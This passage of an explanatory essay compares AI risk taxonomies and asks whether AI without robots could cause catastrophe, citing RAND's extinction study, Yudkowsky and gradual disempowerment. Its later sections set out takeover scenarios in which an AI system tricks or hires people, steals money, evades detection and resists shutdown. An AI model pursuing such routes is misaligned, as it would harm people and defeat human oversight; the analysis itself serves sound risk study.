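
These calculations assume that the software and the technician act independently, but both may rely on the same maintenance schedule. If the technician would close the valve only in cases where the software would have closed it anyway, the total probability stays at 0.125. If the technician would close it only when the software wouldn't, the probability of the middle step rises to 0.9 and the total to 0.225.

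A shared cause can also link all three steps. Suppose the works is either badly run or well run, with equal chances. Each step has a probability of 0.8 in a badly run works and 0.2 in a well-run one, so the average is still 0.5. The probability of a flood from one try is then

$$\frac{0.8^3 + 0.2^3}{2} = 0.26$$

This is more than twice the original figure. Yet if the works stays the same throughout, the probability of at least one flood in ten tries is only about 0.54, because most repeated tries in a well-run works fail for the same reasons. Assuming independence therefore gives too low a probability of a flood for one try and too high a probability for ten.

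In Project Vend, Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to impose financial discipline on the shopkeeper agent, but this second agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots, so multiplying their error rates as if they were independent would have overstated how much protection the second agent added.

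Detection changes the result again. If every failed try has a 30% chance of alerting someone who stops the agent, the original ten tries give

$$0.125 \sum_{k=0}^{9} (0.875 \times 0.7)^k \approx 0.32$$

After that, further tries add almost nothing, because someone will probably have stopped the agent already. This protection works only if people have time to respond between tries. An agent that sent ten commands to ten valves within a second could finish before anyone read the first alert, which would bring the figure back to 0.74 if the tries were independent. This would be harder with ten technicians, because they take longer to reach their valves and may phone one another on the way.

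## How other risk taxonomies class interaction with the environment

After a flood at a waterworks, an engineer wants to know what closed the valve. The manager wants to know how closely to supervise the agent in future, and a regulator may want to know whether anyone intended the damage. People have built taxonomies of AI risk to answer each of these questions, so the same event can appear under very different headings. Three cases help to compare them:

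- A warehouse robot stacks crates in a hall where people also work.
- A coding agent maintains the live server of an online pharmacy and can change its software and its customer records.
- A political campaign's chatbot talks with voters and tries to win them over to a candidate.

Under the effector test, each case belongs to a different route. Few other taxonomies separate the cases as clearly, and some put the robot and the coding agent in the same class.

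### Where an agent acts

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an agent's ability to perceive and change its environment its *efficacy*, and they rate it in a matrix of impact against environment. The matrix has four levels of impact:

1. **Observation only.** The agent perceives its environment but cannot change it.
2. **Minor**, which the matrix calls "constrained". The agent has few actions or weak ones, and their effects are usually local and temporary.
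3. **Intermediate.** The agent can make substantial, lasting changes to several parts of its environment.
4. **Comprehensive.** The agent can reshape its environment in many respects and comes close to controlling it.

A *simulated* environment, such as a board game on a computer, has fixed boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a *mediated* environment, an AI agent affects the real world only through people who interpret its outputs or act on them. In a *physical* environment, the agent handles material objects without a person in between.

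| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Higher scores mean more potential impact and therefore more risk. Above the bottom row, the scores follow a simple rule. If $i$ is the impact level and $e$ the environment, each numbered from 1 to 3, then

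$$E = i + e - 1$$

Moving an agent from a mediated to a physical environment adds as much to its score as raising its impact from minor to intermediate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the Go-playing system AlphaGo at E.1, ChatGPT-3.5 at E.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at E.3 and a Waymo car at E.4. Their examples of E.5 are fully autonomous humanoid robots and controllers of critical infrastructure.

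The warehouse robot belongs in the physical column, but its impact level is debatable because a falling crate affects only a small area but can cause a lasting injury, such as a crushed foot.

The coding agent doesn't fit any column well. The pharmacy's server is not a simulation, because its customers are real and nobody can count on being able to reset it. The environment is not mediated either, because the agent can delete a record without anyone acting on its output. The agent also doesn't handle material objects. If its impact is intermediate, it scores E.2, E.3 or E.4, depending on the column chosen. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have the same difficulty with Claude, which they say acts mainly in a mediated environment but can shape the world more directly through computer operations. That compromise is reasonable for a chatbot with a few tools, but less so for an agent whose whole job is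 to change a server.

A fourth column for live software would solve this problem, but it is hard to rank. Backups make many changes to software reversible, which suggests ranking it below the physical column. But an agent can alter every record in a database within seconds, far faster than any robot could make comparable changes in a warehouse.

The order of the existing columns is also open to dispute. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix only as initial guidance and say that the relative weights of the three environments may need adjusting for particular uses. The main reason to rank physical environments above mediated ones is that a machine can cause irreversible harm without anyone's agreement. But a chatbot can reach many more people than a robot. If a medical chatbot told 200,000 people to take a dangerous dose and one in 10,000 did so, it would poison 20 people, probably more than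 a faulty warehouse robot would injure before someone switched it off. An assessor could allow for this by giving the chatbot a higher impact level, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list scale as a possible extra dimension, which suggests that the present levels do not fully capture it.

They also suggest a way to measure impact, called *empowerment*, which is how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. Formally, it is

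$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

where $A$ is the agent's actions, $S'$ its later sensor readings, and $I$ the amount of information that one carries about the other. The agent's choice of actions, $p(a)$, is whichever makes this amount largest. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's version the value runs from 0 to 1, and the boundaries between minor, intermediate and comprehensive impact are at 0.33 and 0.67. This could make ratings less subjective, but it would count only changes that the agent can sense. The pharmacy's agent gets a message when it deletes a record, whereas the campaign's chatbot never finds out how anyone voted. Empowerment would therefore tend to underrate influence on people.

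### What an agent changes

*ComBodied Agents* (2026) classes agents by the kind of state that changes. Digital agents mainly change digital states, while embodied agents change physical or simulated physical ones. "Combodied" agents, the third class, model a person's changing state and support that person. The classes can overlap, as when a digital planner directs a robot.

This division is close to the three routes, and the pharmacy's agent fits easily into the digital class. The campaign's chatbot is harder to place, because a combodied agent must by definition preserve or strengthen human agency, and a chatbot that manipulates voters weakens it. The definition suits a paper about designing helpful agents, but an assessor who used it would have no class for the chatbots most likely to do harm.

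According to *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), an agent's action space may include external tools, new tools that it creates, other agents, virtual environments and physical environments, or the agent may produce only outputs. This list leaves out people, who appear under a separate characteristic, the agent's interactions, which can be with other agents, humans or the environment. The campaign's chatbot would therefore have an action space of "only output", even though its outputs may change votes.

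A simpler option for language models is to divide affordances into coding, tool use and persuasion. This leaves out the warehouse robot, but it usefully gives code its own class, because code can outlast the agent's access. The pharmacy's agent might write a security flaw into the website that a criminal exploits a year later, after the agent has lost its login. On a live server, though, the agent often writes a program and runs it in the same minute, so many of its actions are both coding and tool use. Persuasion also fits awkwardly among affordances because it is a skill.

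Participants at a NIST workshop of about 140 experts suggested grouping tools by the action they enable, by the access they have, such as permission to write data, or by risk. Stein takes the first approach, dividing agent tools into perception, reasoning and action. A tool that only reads the pharmacy's records looks harmless when tools are grouped by action or write permission, but it should rank high when they are grouped by risk, because the records show what medicines people take.

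### Sources of risk in the EU's Code of Practice

Companies that offer the most advanced models in the EU have to consider what could lead a model to cause large-scale harm. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is meant to help them comply with the AI Act. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), calls the code voluntary and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

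The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in full from the Future of Life Institute, covers *systemic risks*, which are specific to the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Appendix 1.3 gives non-exhaustive lists of possible sources of these risks under three headings.

| Heading | Sources listed |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (14) | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other weapons; serious and lasting violation of fundamental rights; manipulation, persuasion or deception; autonomous operation; learning new tasks; long-term planning, forecasting or strategy; reasoning about itself; evading human oversight; copying or improving itself, or modifying the environment it runs in; automating AI research; handling several kinds of data, such as text and images; using tools, including computers; controlling physical systems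 |
| Propensities (10) | Conflict with human intentions; conflict with human values; using capabilities harmfully; hallucinating, producing misinformation or obscuring sources; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance; disregard for the law; pursuing goals or power and resisting correction; collusion with other AI systems; poor coordination or conflict with them |
| Affordances and other sources (13) | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems, including critical infrastructure; scalability; release strategy; level of human oversight; guardrails that attackers can remove; exposure to theft or leaks of the model; weak infrastructure security; numbers of business users and end users; balance between attack and defence; vulnerability of the affected social or natural environment; lack of explainability or transparency; interactions with other AI systems; unsuitable use |

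The Code lists all three routes among its capabilities, as tool use, control of physical systems, and manipulation, persuasion or deception. Tool use and control of physical systems overlap, because the Code defines tool use to include interacting with hardware outside the model. The Code also lists tools and physical systems among its affordances, so it separates the skill of using them from access to them more clearly than the 2025 hazard taxonomy does.

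The Code has no entry specifically for access to people. The closest entries are the number of users and the vulnerability of the social environment. An assessor could use these to record that a chatbot talks with a million voters, but not that a chatbot's only user is a finance minister.

The Code also covers influence on people in Appendix 1.4, which names four systemic risks that signatories must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and *harmful manipulation*. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The finance minister's chatbot could fall under this risk even though it has only one user. The Code therefore treats manipulation as a capability, an example of a harmful propensity and an outcome.

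The campaign's chatbot fits the description if it distorts voters' beliefs on a large scale. Accidental influence is harder to fit because of the word "strategic." The ChatGPT update that flattered users in April 2025, for example, influenced people without any strategy, so an assessor might have to consider it under a broader heading, such as public mental health.

The Code's four named risks don't include robot accidents or an accidental deletion at a pharmacy. A company would have to identify such hazards through the Code's more general process, which includes risks of major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure. An injury to one warehouse worker would hardly count as systemic, but a fault that made thousands of robots or servers fail on the same day might.

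### Who caused a harm, and what kind it was

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of AI risks, mostly leaves out how a system acts. It contains 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, classified in two ways. The *causal* taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The *domain* taxonomy has seven domains, such as privacy and misinformation, divided into 24 subdomains.

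Suppose the warehouse robot misjudges a distance and breaks a worker's arm, while the coding agent picks the wrong table and deletes the pharmacy's prescriptions. In both cases an AI system causes the harm unintentionally and after deployment, and the harm belongs in the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness". The repository would therefore put the two accidents together, although a fence would have prevented only the injury and a backup could have reversed only the deletion.

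It is better at separating cases with different motives. If the campaign deliberately has its chatbot deceive voters, the cause is human and intentional, and the risk belongs under disinformation and influence at scale. If the chatbot makes up facts by accident, the cause is an unintentional act by an AI system, and the risk belongs under false or misleading information. The voter is the effector in both cases, so a classification by route would not distinguish them, even though the first needs rules about what campaigns may do and the second needs a more accurate model.

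Slattery and colleagues attributed 42% of the risks they could classify in existing frameworks to AI systems and 38% to humans. The rest were ambiguous or arose from interaction between the two. Intentional and unintentional causes each accounted for 35%. These figures count entries in frameworks, so a risk that appears in ten frameworks can count ten times, even if it has never happened. They therefore show what researchers write about rather than how often harm occurs.

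The average framework covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and 7% of frameworks covered risks from several AI agents interacting. The repository is therefore useful for finding risks an assessor has overlooked. It doesn't record how likely or severe the risks are or how they interact, and Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether independent users would classify new risks in the same way. Citing a subdomain by number alone can be ambiguous, because 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons in the paper but fraud and targeted manipulation on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, *AI Risk Repository*.

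### How closely to supervise an agent

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, propose a procedure for companies to decide what controls to put on an agent before deploying it. They distinguish seven types of agent: autonomous agents, coding assistants, decision support systems, physical agents, knowledge assistants, tool-using agents and transaction agents. These types are based on different criteria. Physical agents are defined by their effector, coding assistants by their task and autonomous agents by their lack of supervision. The pharmacy's agent could therefore belong to three types at once.

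An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. These include its autonomy, what it has authority to do, how many systems it can reach, how far harm could spread, whether people can undo its actions and how sensitive its data are. A separate scale rates autonomy from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch. The scores lead to one of three tiers:

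- Tier 1 requires a score of 1 on every dimension and an average below 1.5.
- Tier 2 applies if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5.
- Tier 3 applies if any score is 3 or the agent's autonomy is L5.

The highest score determines the tier, so that several low scores cannot hide a serious danger. The average never changes the tier under these rules, although Liu and colleagues say it helps to separate low from medium risk. If every score is 1, the average is also 1, and a single 2 is enough for Tier 2.

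The following profiles are illustrative scores that Liu and colleagues gave to typical agents.

| Type of agent | Total | Average | Dimensions scored 3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 23 | 1.92 | Autonomy, action authority, spread of harm, reversibility | 3 |
| Tool-using | 25 | 2.08 | System reach, paths by which data can leave | 3 |
| Decision support | 17 | 1.42 | Data sensitivity | 3 |
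| Transaction | 15 | 1.25 | None | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | 14 | 1.17 | None | 2 |

The warehouse robot and the coding agent would both be in Tier 3. The robot matches the physical profile, and Liu and colleagues expect coding assistants connected to live systems to be in Tier 3. Based on the tier alone, both would get the same kinds of control, such as outside validation and continuous monitoring. The separate dimensions are more informative because they show that the main problem is irreversible action for a typical physical agent and the number of systems within reach for a typical tool-using agent.

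The framework has a gap in how it covers agents like the campaign's chatbot, because none of its twelve dimensions measures how strongly an agent can influence its users. Of the seven types, the chatbot most resembles a knowledge assistant, and because it only talks, its authority to act counts as "read-only or advisory", the lowest score. It should still reach Tier 3, because the scoring guide gives anything public-facing a 3 for spread of harm. But the illustrative profile for knowledge assistants has a 1 on that dimension, even though its examples include customer-facing question-and-answer agents.

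The transaction profile has a similar problem. The scoring guide gives a 3 to agents with full authority to execute transactions, yet the profile gives the typical transaction agent a 1, the score for agents that only read or advise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and these examples suggest that two assessors could easily put the same agent in different tiers.

### What depends on the choice

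Whether a taxonomy classes a risk as a capability, an affordance or an outcome affects who deals with it. Developers can test a model's capabilities before anyone uses it. The deployer, the company or person who puts the system to use, mostly decides its affordances. Outcomes appear only in society, where someone has to look for them.

In the pharmacy's case, the developer can test how often the model writes a destructive command by mistake. But the developer may not know whether the pharmacy gave the model a login that permits deletion, or whether the pharmacy has backups. If two pharmacies use the same model and only one lets it delete records, the test gives the same result for both, even though the pharmacy that allows deletion is in much more danger.

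According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, many safety frameworks from companies that develop advanced models deal mainly with what models can do and tend to do, and less systematically with affordances and the setting of use. The companies typically require new safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. British nuclear regulation instead sets limits on the risk of death. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

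The companies' approach is reasonable because they can test their own models but can't inspect every customer's server. Testing can also reveal that a model is prone to mistakes before pharmacies lose their records. But a capability threshold can't show whether a pharmacy has made a dangerous choice, so the pharmacy needs its own assessment.

The Code of Practice is similarly limited because it applies to providers of models and not to AI systems as such, although providers must take foreseeable uses into account. It lets providers use a change in a model's affordances to trigger new tests, which would make sense if a provider gave its model control of a web browser. But it doesn't bind others who give the model access, such as a pharmacy that gives it a password.

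For harmful manipulation, the Code names an outcome, but to judge whether the risk is acceptable, signatories must define levels of risk by what the model can do. They may add other measures. Capability tests can show how far a conversation with a model shifts opinions in an experiment, but not how many voters will have such a conversation. The Code also requires monitoring after release, and suggests user feedback, public forums and privacy-preserving analysis of how the model is used. User feedback is a weak way to detect manipulation, because people who don't realise that a chatbot has misled them won't report it.

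Classing risks by route is useful because many safeguards work on a particular effector. For example, force limits and fences apply to machines, while narrow permissions and backups apply to software. These safeguards help whether the cause is a mistake, a hijacking or deliberate misuse. Looking at each route in turn also exposes gaps, such as ARC's lack of a dimension for influence on people.

The objections to such classes are serious, however. Actions often involve several routes, so they are easy to count more than once. Suppose a company records ten incidents, of which six involve only software, three involve software and people, and one involves software, people and a machine. Listing each incident under every route produces $6 + 3 \times 2 + 1 \times 3 = 15$ entries. A manager who mistook these for separate incidents would overestimate the total by 50%. Listing each incident only under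 its last effector would keep the total at ten, but could hide software's role in four of them.

Classifying by route also leaves out motive and severity. A robot that scratches a crate and a robot that breaks someone's neck belong to the same class, as do an agent that deletes records by mistake and one that deletes them for a blackmailer. An assessor who sorted everything by route might spend time deciding whether a motorised valve counts as physical actuation and never consider who would want to close it. A list of routes can also give a false sense of completeness, a danger that Ziosi and colleagues note for risk taxonomies in general.

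These objections are strongest against using the route as the only label, or as a measure of danger. They are much weaker if an assessor records each scenario once and labels its route, motive and severity separately. The pharmacy's entry might then read "programmatic tool use, accident, 80,000 customers without prescriptions for two days". The pharmacy might limit the agent's permissions because of the route, test the model for careless mistakes because of the motive, and use the severity to decide how much to spend on both.

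## Whether an AI system without robots could cause a catastrophe

An incident at a pharmacy or a warehouse can do only limited harm, but some researchers think that AI systems could one day kill most of humanity or permanently take control of its future. People often reply that software can't move physical objects by itself, so nobody needs to worry about this until robots are common.

### The argument from lack of a body

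Set out in premises, the reply runs as follows.

1. Harm on a massive scale requires physical change, such as a spreading disease or a failing power grid.
2. Physical change requires an effector.
3. AI systems control few machines.
4. Therefore, the danger of a catastrophe from AI is small until robots are common.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone, because the third covers only machines, not programs or people. The argument also needs the assumption that an AI system couldn't cause large physical changes through anything other than machines. People who make the argument seldom state this assumption, although most of the dispute is about it.

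Physical change requires an effector by definition. The claim that AI systems control few machines is mostly true of robots. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that few if any robots can repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. The claim is less true of machinery in general, because software has run pumps, substations and chemical plants for decades. In an exercise by RAND, a US research organisation, a hypothetical AI system controlled water and power supplies as well as robots and drones. Operators can keep such controls off the internet, so the number of machines an AI system could reach varies from plant to plant.

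Robots may not stay scarce for long. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The calculation leaves out electricity and repairs and assumes the robot is as capable as the worker it replaces, but it suggests that companies would buy such robots quickly once they existed. Another RAND paper warns that millions of robots might then be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI system, though good security practices could reduce the risk. A government that waited for robots to become common before preparing could therefore have very little time left.

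### People as substitutes for machines

The best-known reply to the argument is *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It imagines a system far more intelligent than any human that designs biological molecules and orders them from commercial laboratories by e-mail. The system then pays or tricks somebody to get them combined. The product is a primitive molecular machine, which the system uses to build better ones until it no longer needs human help. Yudkowsky imagined this taking about a week, and expected a real superintelligence to think of something better.

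The early steps are easy to believe, since software can place an order and AI agents can already advertise for workers. The molecular machinery is much more doubtful. Nobody has built anything like it, and nobody knows whether intelligence alone could design it without years of failed experiments. AI has become very good at predicting protein structures since 2020, but laboratories still have to test new designs because many don't work.

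Later versions of the reply depend less on new technology. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can act only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about an equally large population of AI systems.

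An AI system without robots can be compared to a powerful person, because powerful people rarely do physical work themselves. A general can destroy a city without touching a weapon. But a general has legal authority, an established army and soldiers who know whom they are obeying. An AI system could not get any of these just by being intelligent.

### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, a RAND team examined whether AI could kill everyone. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI system could succeed, and left aside whether it would try.

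The table combines Vermeer's account with passages that The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes from the report.

| Scenario | Main obstacle | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves | Undetermined, but RAND could not rule it out |
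| Deliberate heating with very powerful greenhouse gases | Somebody might notice the production | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

Extinction is a very demanding standard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

RAND concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, links to key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Robots aren't on the list, and in the pathogen scenario RAND accepted that an AI system could act physically through either human helpers or generally capable robots. The study therefore only partly supports the argument that an AI system without a body couldn't cause a catastrophe,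 since people could do the physical work instead of robots, at least until most people were dead.

The objective could also come from a person who wanted extinction and instructed the AI system to cause it. RAND's broader wording covers this case because it requires only that some "actor" deliberately seek extinction.

The hypothesis was hard to refute because nobody can show conclusively what a system that doesn't yet exist could do, so the failure to refute it is weak reassurance. Vermeer himself writes that it isn't absurd to think AI could one day kill everyone. RAND also recognised that an attacker might combine several methods, and that survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

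The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that an advanced system would have no reason to limit itself to these three methods. One reader replied that critics should then suggest another. The reader has a point, since a method nobody can name is poor evidence of danger, but a study of three methods can't rule out others.

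Vermeer opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain danger. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving surveillance for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. The first three measures would help even if no AI system were involved.

### Suppliers, workers and repair crews

Plans that look simple in outline meet many obstacles in practice. Many companies that make DNA to order screen both the order and the customer, though this screening covers only orders placed with those companies. Hired helpers may be incompetent, as most of the novices in the laboratory trial were. Even in software, ordinary checks can delay an AI agent for a long time, as they did when Claude Mythos 5 tried to sign up for an e-mail account.

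Workers also ask questions, and the chance that somebody raises the alarm grows quickly with the number of people involved. If each of $n$ people independently has a probability $p$ of reporting the scheme, the probability that nobody does is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each person has a probability $p = 0.05$ of reporting something, the chance that nobody does is 60% for ten people but only 8% for fifty. At that rate, an AI system might hide a plan that involves few people but not one that involves many. But if each errand looks so ordinary that $p$ is 0.001, there is an 82% chance that none of 200 people would report anything.

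Nobody has measured how suspicious people are of AI employers in such cases. The persuasion experiments covered opinions, petitions and small payments, so they are weak evidence of whether people would help with something alarming.

The need for upkeep is a more serious obstacle. Data centres need electricity and replacement parts, which come from power plants and chip factories staffed by people. According to RAND's report, the infrastructure that AI relies on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. An AI system with long-term goals would therefore have a reason to keep its maintainers alive and working. This is less reassuring if the system is recklessly pursuing a short-term goal, or if the person controlling it is willing to die too.

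One reader of Understanding AI proposes banning robots that could maintain computers, so that computers stay dependent on people. Such a ban would be expensive and would do little good unless every country with the necessary industry adopted it.

### Growth that begins with human labour

People may also end this dependence because doing so is profitable. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from the institute Forethought, describes how physical production might grow once AI can do most mental work. AI systems would begin by directing human workers. Later, robot factories would build more robot factories without human labour, and eventually atomic-scale machines could build almost anything.

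AI systems would not need progress in robotics to direct human workers. Workers could wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI system watch them and give advice in real time. Other systems could reorganise whole factories. Many office workers would move to manual jobs because AI had made their mental work worthless.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could rise about tenfold at this stage. They multiply gains of 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run organisations and 2 from additional manual workers, which gives 12, and round down. The factors may overlap, since some firms are well run partly because they employ good workers. Doubling the number of workers may also add little output if they must share the same machines. But the estimate for individual workers assumes that productivity follows a bell curve, and the gain could be larger if the best workers are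 many times better than average. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough, and the figure supports little more than the claim that the increase could be large.

They expect robots to multiply quickly after that. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, but they tentatively suggest that with plenty of AI labour it could at first double in about one. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or 60 years at the old pace and ten at the new one. It would be faster still if robots became easier to make as their numbers grew. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, a thousandfold increase would take

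$$3 + \frac{3}{2} + \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{8} \approx 5.4 \text{ years}$$

Shortages of raw materials or energy could slow this down, a possibility that Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

If Davidson and Hadshar are right about the order of events, AI systems would direct a lot of physical work by human workers while robots were still scarce. The workers could still strike or go home, so the AI systems would not control them. But if an AI system had designed the whole plan, even the managers might not understand the plan's purpose.

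### Taking control without killing everyone

An AI system wouldn't need to be able to survive without people to cause a catastrophe short of extinction. The fourth of the six severity levels in Wisakanto and colleagues' framework begins at 40,000 deaths, or about one in every 200,000 people alive. A disaster of that size would still leave plenty of people to run the power stations that supply the AI system's electricity.

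The Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND should have studied loss of control, which would take far less killing than extinction. As an example, it cites the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. Once in control, an AI system could cause extinction by any method and at any pace.

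The surrender required more than the percentage suggests, because the German army had already invaded and the Dutch had good reason to expect more bombing. To make an equally credible threat, an AI system would need effectors it could use repeatedly, or people willing to fight for it. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI system could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use it to hire people. It is hard to know how many of them would keep working once they understood the job.

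### Small harms that add up

All these scenarios involve a deliberate plan. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a sudden catastrophe caused by one extremely capable system *decisive*, and contrasts it with an *accumulative* catastrophe that nobody plans. The accumulative hypothesis has four main premises:

- Many AI systems cause local disruptions, none of which threatens humanity by itself.
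- The disruptions spread through connected economic, political and military systems.
- They make one another worse as they spread.
- Society gradually loses its ability to correct itself, until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and countries that no longer trust one another drift into war.

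The deaths in this story come from physical changes, which is consistent with the sceptic's first premise. But AI does its damage through software and public opinion, and people commit much of the violence. The collapse doesn't depend on robots, though they could make the war worse.

Whether such a collapse is plausible depends on how fast society repairs the damage. Suppose new disruptions add $d$ points of damage each year and society repairs a fraction $r$ of the existing damage. The damage $x$ then changes as follows:

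$$x_{t+1} = (1-r)\,x_t + d$$

Damage levels off at $d/r$, the amount added each year divided by the fraction repaired each year. In an invented example with 5 new points a year and 10% repaired, damage settles at 50 points, so a society that collapses at 80 is safe. If distrust then halves the repair rate to 5%, damage rises towards 100 and passes 80 after about 18 years, even though the yearly disruptions are no larger. Kasirzadeh gives no estimates of repair rates and leaves setting thresholds to other work.

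Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes things worse. People who saw their society declining would protest, organise and demand new laws, which could raise $r$ in this model. Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries, but they never reverse the overall decline. Jedlička still expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause serious social conflict.

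Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic did reach almost everyone, but most economies recovered, and the same connections helped to distribute vaccines. It is therefore a poor example of irreversible collapse, and the claim that society could never recover is the least supported part of her argument.

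### Losing control without a disaster

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) challenge the first premise more directly by describing a catastrophe that doesn't need an attack, a blackout or a war. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't work without human labour.

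In the US, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A café sells the coffee its customers want because they have money, and they mostly have money because somebody needs their work. If AI can do that work better and more cheaply, companies that use it will outcompete those that keep employing people. People then lose income, and with it much of their influence over what the economy produces.

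The effects spread from the economy to politics. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who pay little tax. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the trend harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems that do what their designers intend would not prevent this, since each company could be using them as it wished.

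Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how capable AI could lead to job losses that leave people unable to afford to survive. It classes the risk as unintentional and spread across many agents, so there would be no single rogue system to switch off.

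Jedlička mainly objects that people in this account slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this by arguing that people may be unable to coordinate against companies with growing power over the state and culture. Experience with oil revenue suggests that both sides could be right. Some governments that live on oil give their citizens little say, as the theory predicts. But Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from.

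The scarcity of robots is also a problem for the theory. As long as soldiers, electricians and farm workers are human, they can refuse to enforce an order or to keep the power on. Davidson and Hadshar expect more people to do manual work at first, and think their wages might rise. Relative disempowerment seems plausible without robots, but absolute disempowerment would be much harder while the economy still needed human manual labour. The sceptic is therefore partly right, because it may take robots to make a loss of control permanent.

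### Disagreements about facts and about what counts

Researchers could settle some of these disputes by measuring how many power and water controls an intruder can reach, how often hired workers refuse or report suspicious jobs, and how quickly the number of robots grows.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. None of these abilities necessarily requires a robot. The safety report came out in February, before companies disclosed that models under test had broken into real systems, so its conclusion may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

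Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, including those about robots and hired workers. Suppose AI systems run the economy, everyone has twice today's income, and people have permanently lost the power to change course. A severity scale that counts deaths and financial losses would score this outcome as zero, and RAND's study would not cover it because everyone survives. Kulveit and colleagues would call it an enormous loss of human potential. Anyone who finds it acceptable disagrees with them about whether people need to control their future or only to live well in it.

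RAND and the Existential Risk Observatory disagree about which outcome matters, and so about whether to study extinction or loss of control. They also disagree about the facts, including whether an AI system could hire enough people to do what robots can't. Another factual question is whether a loss of control would be permanent, but people might find that out only by trying to take control back and failing.
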